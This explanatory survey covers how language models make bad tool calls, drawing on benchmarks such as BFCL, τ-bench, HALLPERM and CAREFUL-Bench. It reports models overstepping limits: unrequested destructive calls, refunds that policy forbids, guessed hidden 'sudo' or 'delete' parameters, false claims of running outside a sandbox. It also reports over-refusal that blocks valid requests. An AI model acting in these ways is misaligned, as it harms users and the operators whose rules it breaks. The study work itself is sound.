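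Other studies define the error even more broadly. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts a call as a hallucination if it uses the wrong available tool or if no suitable tool exists. In *StateMirror* (2026), 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs contained at least one "hallucinated tool call". The term appears to cover calls based on false assumptions about the environment, such as the contents of a project. The figure is also a share of runs, not calls, so it can't be compared with the per-call rates above.

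### Effect on the task

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at whether these errors make tasks fail in *The Tool Decathlon*, a benchmark also known as Toolathlon. Its 108 tasks involve real applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. A task offers about 70 tools on average and takes around 20 turns. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of them.

Li and colleagues separate calls to non-existent tools from errors that arise while a tool runs. Every model caused execution errors, but their frequency did not correlate significantly with a model's overall success rate. An error message can help, because the model can learn from it how the tool works. They consider calls to non-existent tools more likely to lower the final score, and note that the leading models made few of them.

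They also compared runs of the same model with and without tool-call errors. For most models, the runs with errors succeeded less often, and the gap was widest for GPT-5. These results don't prove that the errors caused the failures, because a hard task takes more calls, which gives the model more chances to make an error and more ways to fail for other reasons. For a model that rarely makes errors, the runs that contain one may be those with the hardest tasks.

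The effect of a wrong tool name also depends on the harness. Toolathlon uses OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, whose default at the time was to stop the whole run when the model called a tool that didn't exist. Li and colleagues changed this so that the model receives the error and carries on, so an undeclared call may waste only a turn. In the case the developer reported on Groq's forum, Groq returned the model's call to `brave_search` as normal output, but then rejected the next request because the conversation history contained that call.

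### Prompts designed to provoke the error

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous or contained planted instructions, so the results aren't rates for ordinary use, but they do show how much the calling method matters. Each model received 60 prompts through a provider's tool-calling interface and 60 that described the tools in plain text and asked for a call in JSON. The models named undeclared tools 3 times in 600 with the interface and 34 times in 600 with plain JSON.

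All three undeclared calls made through the interface were to a non-existent `grant_admin` tool, and they came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The interface therefore didn't rule out unlisted names for these models, although Iyer describes it as doing so by enforcing the schema. With plain JSON, even the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 called the non-existent tools `grant_admin` and `wipe_disk`. Opus 4.8 called no undeclared tools either way, but it made only about 18 calls with the interface because it made none in 70% of cases.

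In another test, Iyer merged the tools of several MCP servers into one list and recorded 154 errors. In 40 of them, the model called a name that no server offered. In the other 114, it called a name that two servers shared, and the harness couldn't tell which tool the model meant. Opus 4.8 made errors on 57% of the prompts in this test, but a high rate here mostly reflects duplicate names in the list.

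Iyer also compared checks that a developer might put in front of the tools. A validator that examined only the arguments let through every call to an invented tool. A check that accepted any name within one character of a real one let through a third of them. This second check would allow a near miss such as `issue_refunds` to succeed, but it could also turn a call to a non-existent tool into a real action that the model never specified. An exact comparison with the current declaration rejects every undeclared name and takes only a line or two of code.

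## Arguments that do not fit the schema

When the schema is short and flat, models nearly always supply the right fields, and most bad arguments are wrong values that the schema allows. Even recent models can make more errors when schemas are nested or conversations are long. In July 2026 a developer reported that Claude Opus 4.8, continuing one user's session, added invented fields to about a fifth of its calls to a file-editing tool, which older Claude models didn't do.

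### Kinds of error

Early tool-use benchmarks typically reported success rates without explaining the failures. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defined seven error patterns and found them even in the most prominent models of the time. Three of the patterns concern arguments, which can have the wrong name, type or value. The other four are unreadable output, a wrong function name, too few calls and repeated calls.

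*CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates errors in a parameter's key from errors in its value. A key error is a missing required field or an irrelevant extra one. A value error is a schema mismatch only when the value violates a declared type, range or list of options.

Unparseable JSON is a particular risk when an argument contains a lot of text. In a JSON string, every quotation mark needs a backslash before it and every line break must be written as a two-character code. A model that passes 50 lines of program code may have to write hundreds of these, and one missing backslash can end the string early and make the whole call unreadable. Ronacher found that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, includes a routine that repairs broken character codes, so its developers have presumably seen such errors. Pi, the harness in Ronacher's case, used to wait for a result that never came when a length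 limit cut a call off halfway. Its developers changed it so that a truncated call fails.

Some fields are required only in certain situations. The shop's refund tool might need a bank account number for a refund by bank transfer but not for one to a card. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* lists such fields among those that models often leave out, and also describes models mixing up the arguments of different operations. JSON Schema can express a conditional rule, though not with a plain `required` list. If the developer puts the rule only in the tool's description, the validator can't check it.

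An enumerated argument breaks the schema when the model picks a sensible word that isn't on the list, such as "broken" instead of "damaged" as the reason for a refund. A user's report on Google's developer forum, *[Bug] HTTP 400 after invalid browser_tabs tool call*, describes an agent that called a browser tool with an action that wasn't one of the four allowed (`list`, `new`, `close` and `select`). The validation error listed the valid options, but the run then ended with a generic "invalid argument" message from the server.

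Nesting errors put the right data in the wrong place. Suppose the refund tool took a list called `items`, with an order ID and amount in each entry. The model might send a single entry without the list around it, or write the amount next to `items` instead of inside an entry. The risk grows if a tool accepts more than one shape. Pi's edit tool once took either a single edit with flat fields or a list of edits, and models produced invalid mixtures of the two. Pi 0.63.2 accepted only the list. The next release, Pi 0.64.0, began converting arguments before validation so that saved sessions with the old flat shape would still work.

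### Simple schemas and missing values

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) built FuncBenchGen to find out which errors are most common in long tool-calling tasks. The program, described in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, generates new tasks for every test, inventing the functions and giving them random names such as `func_yep`. This avoids contamination, a problem with public benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into a model's training data.

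Each task starts as a graph in which every node is a function and every arrow means that one function needs another's output. The program builds a chain of the required length, attaches more required functions to it, and then adds distractors, some of which share input types with the required functions. The model receives the list of functions, a few known values and a target value, but not the graph. It has to work out from the declared types which function to call first, and pass each result to the next. If it supplies a wrong input, the function returns a random number instead of an error, so one early mistake can spoil many later calls.

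GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks that needed five calls and 15% of those that needed 20. Maekawa and colleagues assigned every failed call to the first of four categories that applied. These are each category's shares of a model's errors, not of its calls:

| Model | Function not found | Wrong number of inputs | Value not yet known | Incorrect value | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 20.4% | 6,054 |
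| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 13,180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4% | 0.2% | 69.1% | 28.3% | 5,756 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.9% | 81.3% | 17.9% | 235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 25.8% | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 3,597 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 8,560 |

Calls with too many or too few inputs account for only a few dozen of almost 47,000 errors. In most of the rest, the model supplied a value it hadn't yet looked up, much like requesting a refund with a made-up order number before looking up the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash made few errors mainly because it stopped early, averaging little more than one call in the tasks it failed.

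The average number of calls per task gives a rough error rate per call. GPT-5 made about 18,500 calls, so about a third of them had an error, but almost none of those errors broke the schema's structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 19,000 calls, and roughly 140 of them (0.7%) were to functions that didn't exist, close to its 0.6% rate on *MCP-Bench*.

A simple change to the tools helped with the missing values. Maekawa and colleagues made every function return, along with its result, a list of all the values the model had obtained so far. The list contained no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%.

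FuncBenchGen's schemas are much easier than many real ones. Every value is a three-digit integer and the inputs are flat, so a model can't get an enumeration or a nested list wrong. The function names are random, so no function resembles a tool from the model's training. The near-absence of structural errors therefore doesn't carry over to a tool that looks almost like one the model already knows.

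### Guessing what the user left out

Models also invent values when the user hasn't given enough information. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark for phone assistants, has a measure that mostly captures these guesses, although it sounds like a count of invented fields. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that 76% of requests in logs of real users had fewer than ten tokens, so many of the benchmark's conversations start with a vague request and the user supplies the details over several turns.

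The model has to write a call at every turn, whether or not it has the details. The prompt forbids it to ask questions and tells it to leave unknown fields as empty strings. Ordinary code then compares the call with the schema to see what is still missing. Wang and colleagues define the parameter hallucination rate as a measure of incorrect parameter names:

| Model | First turn, details missing | Last turn, details complete |
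|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.5% | 18.1% |

In their examples of parameter hallucination, models fill declared fields with values that the user never gave. When a user asked for help finding an email, one model searched for the word "mail" and set the maximum number of results to 10. In another example, the assistant asked for a name and an ID number, the user gave only the name Bob, and the model filled in 123456789 as the ID. Both calls are wrong, but a schema validator would accept them if the ID field takes any string.

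Ministral's 52.5% is therefore not a rate of schema mismatches, nor a rate for ordinary use, where most assistants can ask the user for a missing ID. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the fall from the first turn to the last still shows how much of the problem comes from missing information.

### Requests that need an undeclared parameter

A user can also ask for something that a tool supports but its schema doesn't mention. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would then guess a hidden parameter. In one test, a user asks the model to delete all log files in a folder, and the file-management tool accepts `delete`, `recursive` and `sudo`, which its schema doesn't list. The models used a risky hidden parameter in 0.78% of 768 instances, which covered every combination of 16 models, six tools, four ways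 of phrasing each request and two system prompts.

That percentage corresponds to six instances, all from three open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. The eight GPT, Claude and Gemini models had none in what should be 384 instances, which puts the upper bound on their rate at about 0.8%. One of the six tools, a weather service, had no risky parameters and served as a control. Excluding it, the overall rate would be 0.94%.

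If a task needs a capability that the documented parameters don't offer, the standard system prompt tells the model to "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway". A model that guesses `delete: true` is arguably following its instructions. Alam and colleagues consider this prompt typical of production systems, but many developers wouldn't include such a line, and their models would probably guess less often.

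On the other hand, the measure misses many invented fields because it counts only parameters on the benchmark's list of risky hidden ones. A call with `remove: true` instead of `delete: true` would have broken the schema without being counted. Alam and colleagues define a separate category for such wrong guesses, but their breakdown of the results puts every call without a risky hidden parameter under "documented parameters only". The 0.78% is therefore neither a rate for ordinary use nor a full count of schema mismatches in the test.

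The second system prompt told models to submit only listed parameters and to tell the user if those weren't enough. With it, the rate fell from 0.93% to 0.60%. These percentages are consistent with four instances out of 432 and two out of 336, although the design implies 384 for each prompt. The drop doesn't show that the stricter prompt helps, because if the prompt made no difference and the groups were the same size, there would be a more than two-thirds chance of six failures splitting four to two or more unevenly.

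Alam and colleagues put more weight on another figure, a "semantic risk rate" of 66%, which is based on the text around the call rather than the arguments. A filter searches for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", "admin access" or "bypass", and GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the response claims a privilege that the tool doesn't offer. In one example, a user asks the model to run code outside the sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. The model sends a valid call containing only the code and tells the user that it will run outside the sandbox, although the server would run it inside.

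It is a fault to tell the user this, but the call still fits its schema. The measure may also partly reflect how the requests were worded. It reached 100% for the code-running tool across all models and both prompts, and was zero for the weather tool. It also rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%, under the prompt that told models to report missing capabilities, perhaps because more responses then mentioned them. The combined filter and judge agreed closely with human labels on 100 instances, so the figure probably reflects the researchers' definition well, but it can't be used as a rate of bad tool calls.

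### Invented fields in Claude's edits

Ronacher's case, in which invented keys made Pi reject correct edits, involves neither a missing capability nor a prompt that encourages guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 put the keys inside a nested list of replacements, as in this example:

```json
{
  "path": "shop/refunds.py",
  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "limit = 15", "newText": "limit = 20", "requireUnique": true}
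  ]
}
```

Ronacher lists 16 different keys that the model invented, including `kind`, `notes`, `cost` and `forceMatchCount`. They appeared at the end of a replacement.

Ronacher could not reproduce the failure with a fresh request to edit a file. It appeared only in some longer sessions, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. To reproduce it, he needed the transcripts of another user, Petr Baudis. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the thinking blocks, the model's recorded reasoning from earlier turns, halved the rate. With strict mode on, the failure did not occur in his runs.

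Sonnet 5 had the same problem, but none of the older Anthropic models did. Neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tested, which included all those available to him except version 5.6. He left out Claude Fable because he suspected Anthropic's safety classifiers might silently switch him to Opus.

The 20% rate comes from one session, which Ronacher used because it showed the problem, and he doesn't say how many times he ran it. The rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for Claude in general, or even for Claude in Pi. If each edit in a session like this one independently had a 20% chance of rejection, ten edits would have an 89% chance of at least one rejection, and each successful edit would take 1.25 attempts on average. A benchmark made up of single requests would have missed the problem.

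### Did a forgiving harness cause it?

Ronacher suspects that the cause is how Anthropic trains its newer models. Claude Code's source is closed and Anthropic's training environments aren't public, so he relied on the compressed code that Anthropic ships to users.

That code shows a very tolerant harness. It accepts several names for the same parameter, converts values of the wrong type and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. Suppose Anthropic trains Claude in Claude Code, or a copy of it, using reinforcement learning that rewards the model for completing tasks. If the model adds a stray field to an edit, the harness drops the field and makes the edit, and the model is still rewarded, so the training does little to discourage stray fields.

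Claude Code's edit tool also has a different shape from Pi's. It takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all` setting, with no nested list. Ronacher guesses that the model has learned that an edit may have one more optional field. In Pi, after finishing a long `newText` string, the model must write either a closing brace or a comma, and a comma commits it to another key. Because it has learned no name for an extra field in this tool, it makes one up each time, which would explain why the names vary so much.

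The hypothesis fits the timing, the variety of invented keys, and Anthropic's statement that Claude calls tools with trained-in schemas more reliably than custom ones. It fits other details less well. Some of the keys, such as `oldText2` and `newText2`, look like an attempt to add a second replacement, not an optional setting. A learned habit also doesn't by itself explain why fresh requests never triggered the failure, or why removing old reasoning halved its rate. And by Ronacher's account, Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to other edit tools, although Claude Code already existed when Anthropic trained it, so for the hypothesis to hold, something in the training would have to have changed since then.

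The success of strict mode doesn't show why models write undeclared keys, because strict mode would block those keys whatever the cause. To test the cause directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one in a harness that drops undeclared keys and one in a harness that rejects them, and then give both an unfamiliar edit tool. They could run this test on an open model, but only Anthropic could run it on Claude.

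The software developer Willison (2026) also calls the explanation Ronacher's theory. He notes that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use its own editing tool, `apply_patch`, and asks whether independent harnesses should offer several edit tools and use the one that suits each model.

Pi's developers chose a simpler fix. They changed the edit tool's schema to allow extra fields in a replacement, so Pi no longer rejects an otherwise valid edit. A validator would now count no mismatches in the same calls, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Allowing extra fields works for text edits because the old and new text fully specify the change, but it would be riskier for the shop's refund tool. If a model added an invented `dry_run: true` to preview a refund and the harness ignored it, the customer would receive the money.

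## Calls that fall outside the request or the rules

A call can name a declared tool and fit its schema but still be one the model shouldn't have made. Most current models rarely make such calls when a question clearly needs no tool. They make them much more often partway through a task, when something they need is missing. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that seven models still tried to change something on 22% to 48% of the turns that lacked a needed function or value.

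### Why a schema check passes these calls

Suppose three customers write to the online shop about the €18.50 mug. The first wants a new mug, but the model has no tool for sending one, so it issues a refund instead. The second only asks how long refunds take, and the model issues one anyway. The third asks for a refund, and the model issues it even though the shop's instructions reserve refunds above €15 for a human.

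The call can be identical in all three conversations. A validator checks only the call against the schema, so it has to accept all three or none.

A developer can move some rules into the schema. Adding `"maximum": 15` to the amount would turn the third customer's refund into a schema mismatch. But that limit applies to one call at a time, so the model could still send two refunds of €9.25. The schema also can't enforce a rule that allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery, because that depends on the order record, which isn't part of the call.

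Some researchers count these calls together with calls to undeclared tools. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses "tool type hallucination" for calls to either unrelated or invented tools, although checking the tool's name against the declared list catches only the invented ones.

### When no tool fits

Each of BFCL's irrelevance items pairs a request with functions that can't fulfil it, and the model passes if it makes no call. EvalScope counts 240 of these items in the non-live set and 884 in the live set. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that BFCL doesn't check what the model does instead of calling a function, so a model that makes up an answer also passes.

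Training has a very large effect on this score. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, using about 1,800 examples from each. They tested the resulting models on the 240 non-live items and on the no-call examples in the datasets that each model hadn't trained on:

| Training data | Wrong calls on 240 BFCL items | Accuracy on other no-call examples |
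|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | Not reported |
| Greenstein and colleagues' own | 17 | 31.2% (APIGen), 54.3% (ToolACE) |
| ToolACE | 11 | 28.5% (APIGen), 40.5% (Greenstein) |
| APIGen | 6 | 56.3% (ToolACE), 69.4% (Greenstein) |

The untuned model called a tool on almost every item, and tuning on any of the three datasets largely stopped this. The difference between 17 and 11 errors could be due to chance. The last column is more worrying, because models that passed at least 92.9% of BFCL's items did far worse on other no-call examples. In Greenstein and colleagues' dataset, these include requests that leave out a required detail, such as the destination when booking a flight from Paris. A language model graded these answers and may have marked down poor replies as well as unwanted calls, so the column doesn't measure wrong calls alone.

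BFCL's items may be easier because their functions often have little to do with the request. Ross and colleagues designed When2Call to have closer mismatches, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. The model can call a tool, ask for more information, say that it can't help, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong because every question needs a tool. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance items but 61.3% on When2Call. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 35.6% on the BFCL items but 64.3% on When2Call, so a good score on one test doesn't predict a good score on the other.

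*ToolBeHonest*, an earlier benchmark by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, tested whether models could judge if a task was solvable with the tools provided. A model that correctly judges a task unsolvable when asked may still make the call in a real conversation.

Models seem less likely to decline a call when an unsuitable tool has a plausible name. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models that learned to decline when a tool was absent. That training didn't help on BFCL, which always offers some function with a plausible name, and accuracy on the live irrelevance items fell from 74.4% to 66.4%. Training on near misses, where a similar but unsuitable tool was present, raised irrelevance accuracy from 75.0% to 89.6%, which only restored the model's accuracy from before any fine-tuning.

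### When a needed tool is missing

BFCL's missing-function tasks withhold a tool until the turn after the user needs it. These tasks are harder because the other tools fit the conversation. A similar category withholds a required value instead of a tool.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, ran both categories on recent Claude models and a range of small open ones. They also calculated a stricter score, which fails any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated action. They count a call as destructive if it erases or replaces data, affects someone other than the user, spends or transfers money, or operates something physical, such as a car's brakes. These are some of the missing-function results:

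| Model | BFCL score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.5% | 55.5% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 57.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The two xLAM models are small and specialised in tool calling. The 8B version beats Sonnet 5.5 on the official score, but it made 104 unrequested destructive calls in 200 conversations and scores lower than Sonnet when these are counted. Sonnet loses 11 points under the stricter score here, and 2.5 points on the basic multi-turn tasks, where it has every tool from the start. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that models often call a destructive function in place of the missing one.

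Kovalenko and Redchych treat a function as destructive if any of four annotators, two of them language models, marked it as destructive. The annotators disagreed about functions such as the one that overwrites a file, so the count depends on this rule. Haiku's total across the four multi-turn categories is 201 under the rule but would be 70 with one annotator's labels.

Liu and Han found that BFCL's official score also skips the turn these tasks are meant to test, the one where something is missing, because the reference answer for that turn is empty. Berkeley added a check for unwanted calls in October 2024 but removed it eight days later. If a user asks to buy shares without naming the company, a model that guesses and places an order isn't penalized on that turn, and it fails only if the guess makes a later state wrong.

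Liu and Han therefore scored the decision themselves. Every incomplete task is a copy of a complete one with a single function or value removed, so they compared what each model did at the same point in both versions. They counted any attempt to change something, such as placing an order or writing a file, and ignored lookups. A model that always acts would score 100% in the first column below and 0% in the second. The results cover 223 pairs, 116 with a missing function and 107 with a missing value:

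| Model | Acts when nothing is missing | Holds back when something is missing | BFCL score on the incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 22.9% |

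GPT-5.4 refrained from calling a tool most often but ranked sixth of seven on BFCL's own score, so a low missing-function score doesn't mean that a model calls tools recklessly. In *PROOF-Gen*, an untrained Gemma 4 E4B passed none of 60 missing-function tasks, but the same model refrained from calling a tool about half the time in Liu and Han's test.

When models made a call even though the function they needed had been removed, only 5 of 343 attempts named that function. The other 338 called functions that were still declared, so a check of function names would have passed them.

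Some of those attempts were reasonable. If the function for moving a file is missing, a model can copy the file and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed the attempts that started from the same state as the reference answer. Depending on the model, 14% to 24% of these reached the intended result by another route. Giving credit for these routes and for independent steps that the user also requested raises the models' average scores by three to five points but leaves GPT-5.4 first. The remaining attempts make up a large share of the incomplete turns. But those turns were all incomplete by design, so the rate across all of a shop's conversations would be much lower.

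### When no call is needed

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures unnecessary calls with 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool. The other 250 come with the same tools, but the model should answer without calling them.

Of the 19 models, 17 made an unnecessary call on at most 1.61% of the direct questions, and 12 of those made none. With only 250 questions, each of the 12 could still have a true rate of up to 1.2%. The other two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, called a tool on 77.73% and 98.39% of the direct questions. Size doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-72B made no unnecessary calls. Ross and colleagues also found that the Llama models were the only ones they tested that nearly always called a tool.

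Soni's system prompt told every model when to call a tool and when to answer directly. If a developer's prompt lacks this guidance, models may make more unnecessary calls, including the 17 that did well.

Extra calls are common in longer tasks, but most of them only look something up. The reference answers for BFCL's 200 basic multi-turn conversations contain 1,142 calls. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 lookups beyond those in the reference answers, plus 67 other changes and 17 destructive calls. Looking up an order before refunding it is often sensible, even if the reference answer doesn't include that step. The main drawback is token use, since steps not needed for the reference answers took up 15.7% of Sonnet's input tokens. The destructive calls matter more, and five conversations that BFCL marked as correct contained at least one.

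### When the rules forbid the call

The best-known test of whether models follow written rules is τ-bench. One model handles customer service while another plays the customer. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the benchmark puts each domain's policy into the system prompt word for word. An agent that breaks any rule gets no credit, even if it does what the customer wanted. The airline policy, for instance, might allow a refund only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours or bought travel insurance.

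A successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom domain and later a banking domain. The banking domain replaces the single policy text with a collection of documents. UK Government BEIS notes that the agent must consult these documents and find and unlock many of its tools there. An agent can therefore break a rule it never retrieved.

These benchmarks mostly detect violations indirectly, by comparing the final database with the expected one. A forbidden cancellation and an unfinished booking both produce a mismatch, so the pass rate doesn't show which happened. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) estimate that policy violations cause about 25% of the failures in τ²-bench's airline domain. For a model that fails 30% of its runs, this would mean a policy violation in about 7.5% of all runs. Some tasks are designed to tempt the agent to break a rule, so the rate with ordinary customers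 is probably lower.

Checking only the final database also misses some violations. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking they say they made this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the date. If the customer was telling the truth, the result is correct and the run passes. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss. To find such cases, they turned the airline's policy into code that checks each rule before a change. They then replayed the agents' runs and looked for changes the agent made without first retrieving the information the code needed.

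Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed something contained a near-miss: the outcome was right, but the agent had skipped a check. An agent that skips the check will also accept a customer's honest mistake about the date and make a forbidden cancellation.

Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that required actions the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that customers aren't allowed to cancel, so an agent that followed the rules would fail them. Rabinovich and colleagues used a corrected version, so this problem should affect their figures less.

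Some τ-bench policies also require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before certain actions. Models seldom ask for it unprompted. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who could answer questions to BFCL, Claude Haiku 5.5 got confirmation before only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls (3.8%). These calls didn't break any rule, because BFCL has no confirmation policy and the users had already requested most of the actions. Still, a shop that wants its assistant to confirm every refund can't expect the model to ask by default.

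### When models call too little

A model can also fail to call a tool when the request needs one. In *ToolFailBench*, this was by far the more common error for most models. They skipped the call on 11.8% to 28.5% of the 750 questions that needed one, including 14.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Soni's definition includes attempts that didn't produce a valid call, so some of these skips may be malformed calls. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have cut off some reasoning models before they made the call.

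A model that never calls a tool would score 100% on irrelevance, so an irrelevance score is meaningless on its own. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports almost perfect irrelevance scores for Minerva-7B and Moonlight-16B, two models that struggle to make even simple calls.

Training a model to decline can make it decline too often. When Ross and colleagues added examples of asking and declining to the training data of a 4B model, its irrelevance accuracy rose from 41.1% to 67.5%, but its accuracy on requests that did need a call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. They got better results by training the model to prefer a right response over a wrong one for each request. For an 8B model, this method raised irrelevance accuracy from 36.3% to 78.1% without reducing accuracy on requests that needed a call. Xu and colleagues instead gave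 Llama 3.1 8B two extra functions, one for requesting different tools and one for talking to the user, which it could call when it shouldn't use the tools it had been given.

Benchmark scores can understate how well cautious models perform. BFCL's scripted user never answers questions, so a model that asks before acting usually fails the turn. With Kovalenko and Redchych's more responsive user, Haiku's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. In the 101 conversations where this user answered at least once, passes rose from 11 to 29.

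A single instruction can also shift a model from one error towards the other. Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act immediately and not to ask questions or refuse. Its rate of acting on complete turns rose from 83.4% to 97.8%, but its rate of holding back on incomplete ones fell from 78.0% to 65.9%. The average of the two rates barely changed, while BFCL's official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. Telling Gemma 4 31B to ask first raised its average by 4.5 points, because it held back much more often on incomplete turns and acted only slightly less often on complete ones. But its official score fell in three of the four categories.

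Which version is better depends on how often requests are incomplete and what each error costs. Suppose 5% of the shop's refund requests lack something the model needs, and GPT-5.4 behaves as it did in Liu and Han's test. In 1,000 requests, the cautious version would make about 11 unwanted refunds and fail to act on 158 valid requests. The version told to act would make about 17 unwanted refunds and fail to act on 21 valid ones. The cautious version is cheaper only if an unwanted refund costs the shop more than about 23 times as much as a needless delay.

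## Effects of model size, reasoning training and fine-tuning

Larger models tend to write fewer calls that break their schemas, but most of the improvement comes below about 8 billion parameters. A small model trained on tool calls can come close to a model nine times its size. Size has less effect on whether a model declines a request that none of its tools fit. Training a model to reason can make it decline such requests less often, even as it gets better at tasks for which it has the right tools.

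### Size and broken schemas

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 open models on 750 single-turn BFCL items and sorted the failures by type. They wanted to know whether a model's internal activity reveals a bad call, but their error counts also allow comparisons within model families. The last column adds up the failures that involve the form of the call:

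| Model | Unreadable output | Wrong type | Missing argument | Invented tool or argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 7.1% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| xLAM-2 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| xLAM-2 70B | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| CoALM 8B | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| CoALM 70B | 4.8% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
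| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Hermes 3 (8B) | 0.0% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 8.9% |

Training for tool calling closes most of the gap in failure rate between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B without any increase in size. Hermes 3, which its developers trained from the same 8B base model, fails on only 8.9% of items. But it left out a required argument on 13 items and invented a name on 16, compared with none and six for Llama 3.1 8B.

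xLAM-2 and CoALM are both model families specialised for tool calling. The 70B xLAM-2 model has 17 fewer failures than the 8B one, and the 70B CoALM model has 11 more than its 8B version, but either difference could be due to chance.

The rate of wrong types hardly depends on model size either. Every model in the table except Llama 3.1 8B writes them on 2% to 5% of items. Most of these errors probably come from the 150 Java and JavaScript items. Yeats and colleagues also ran five of the 8B models on nearly 36,000 Python calls from Glaive, a public dataset. Four wrote wrong types in at most 0.06% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 19%. Some of these models may have trained on Glaive, though, which would make it an easier test for them.

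The smallest models often fail to write a readable call. Gemma 3 1B's output was unreadable on 52% of the BFCL items. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) counts 658 failures in tests of models with under 2 billion parameters, and 588 of them (89%) contained no JSON that the evaluator could recover. Some of these outputs were Python examples, and others were unfinished.

Even in this range, size is a poor predictor of success. Pythia-1.4B, which never had instruction training, succeeded in at most 3% of attempts. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about a third as many parameters, succeeded in 50% to 100%, depending on the tool. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B got every email call right but failed all 20 weather calls because of their formatting. Its success rate on weather calls rose to 70% when it sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

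The gains from increasing model size also shrink as models get larger when the training is the same. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 as an assistant for financial advisers. The tool error rate, which also covers wrong tools and missing calls, was 20.5% at 8B, 14.0% at 14B and 12.2% at 32B.

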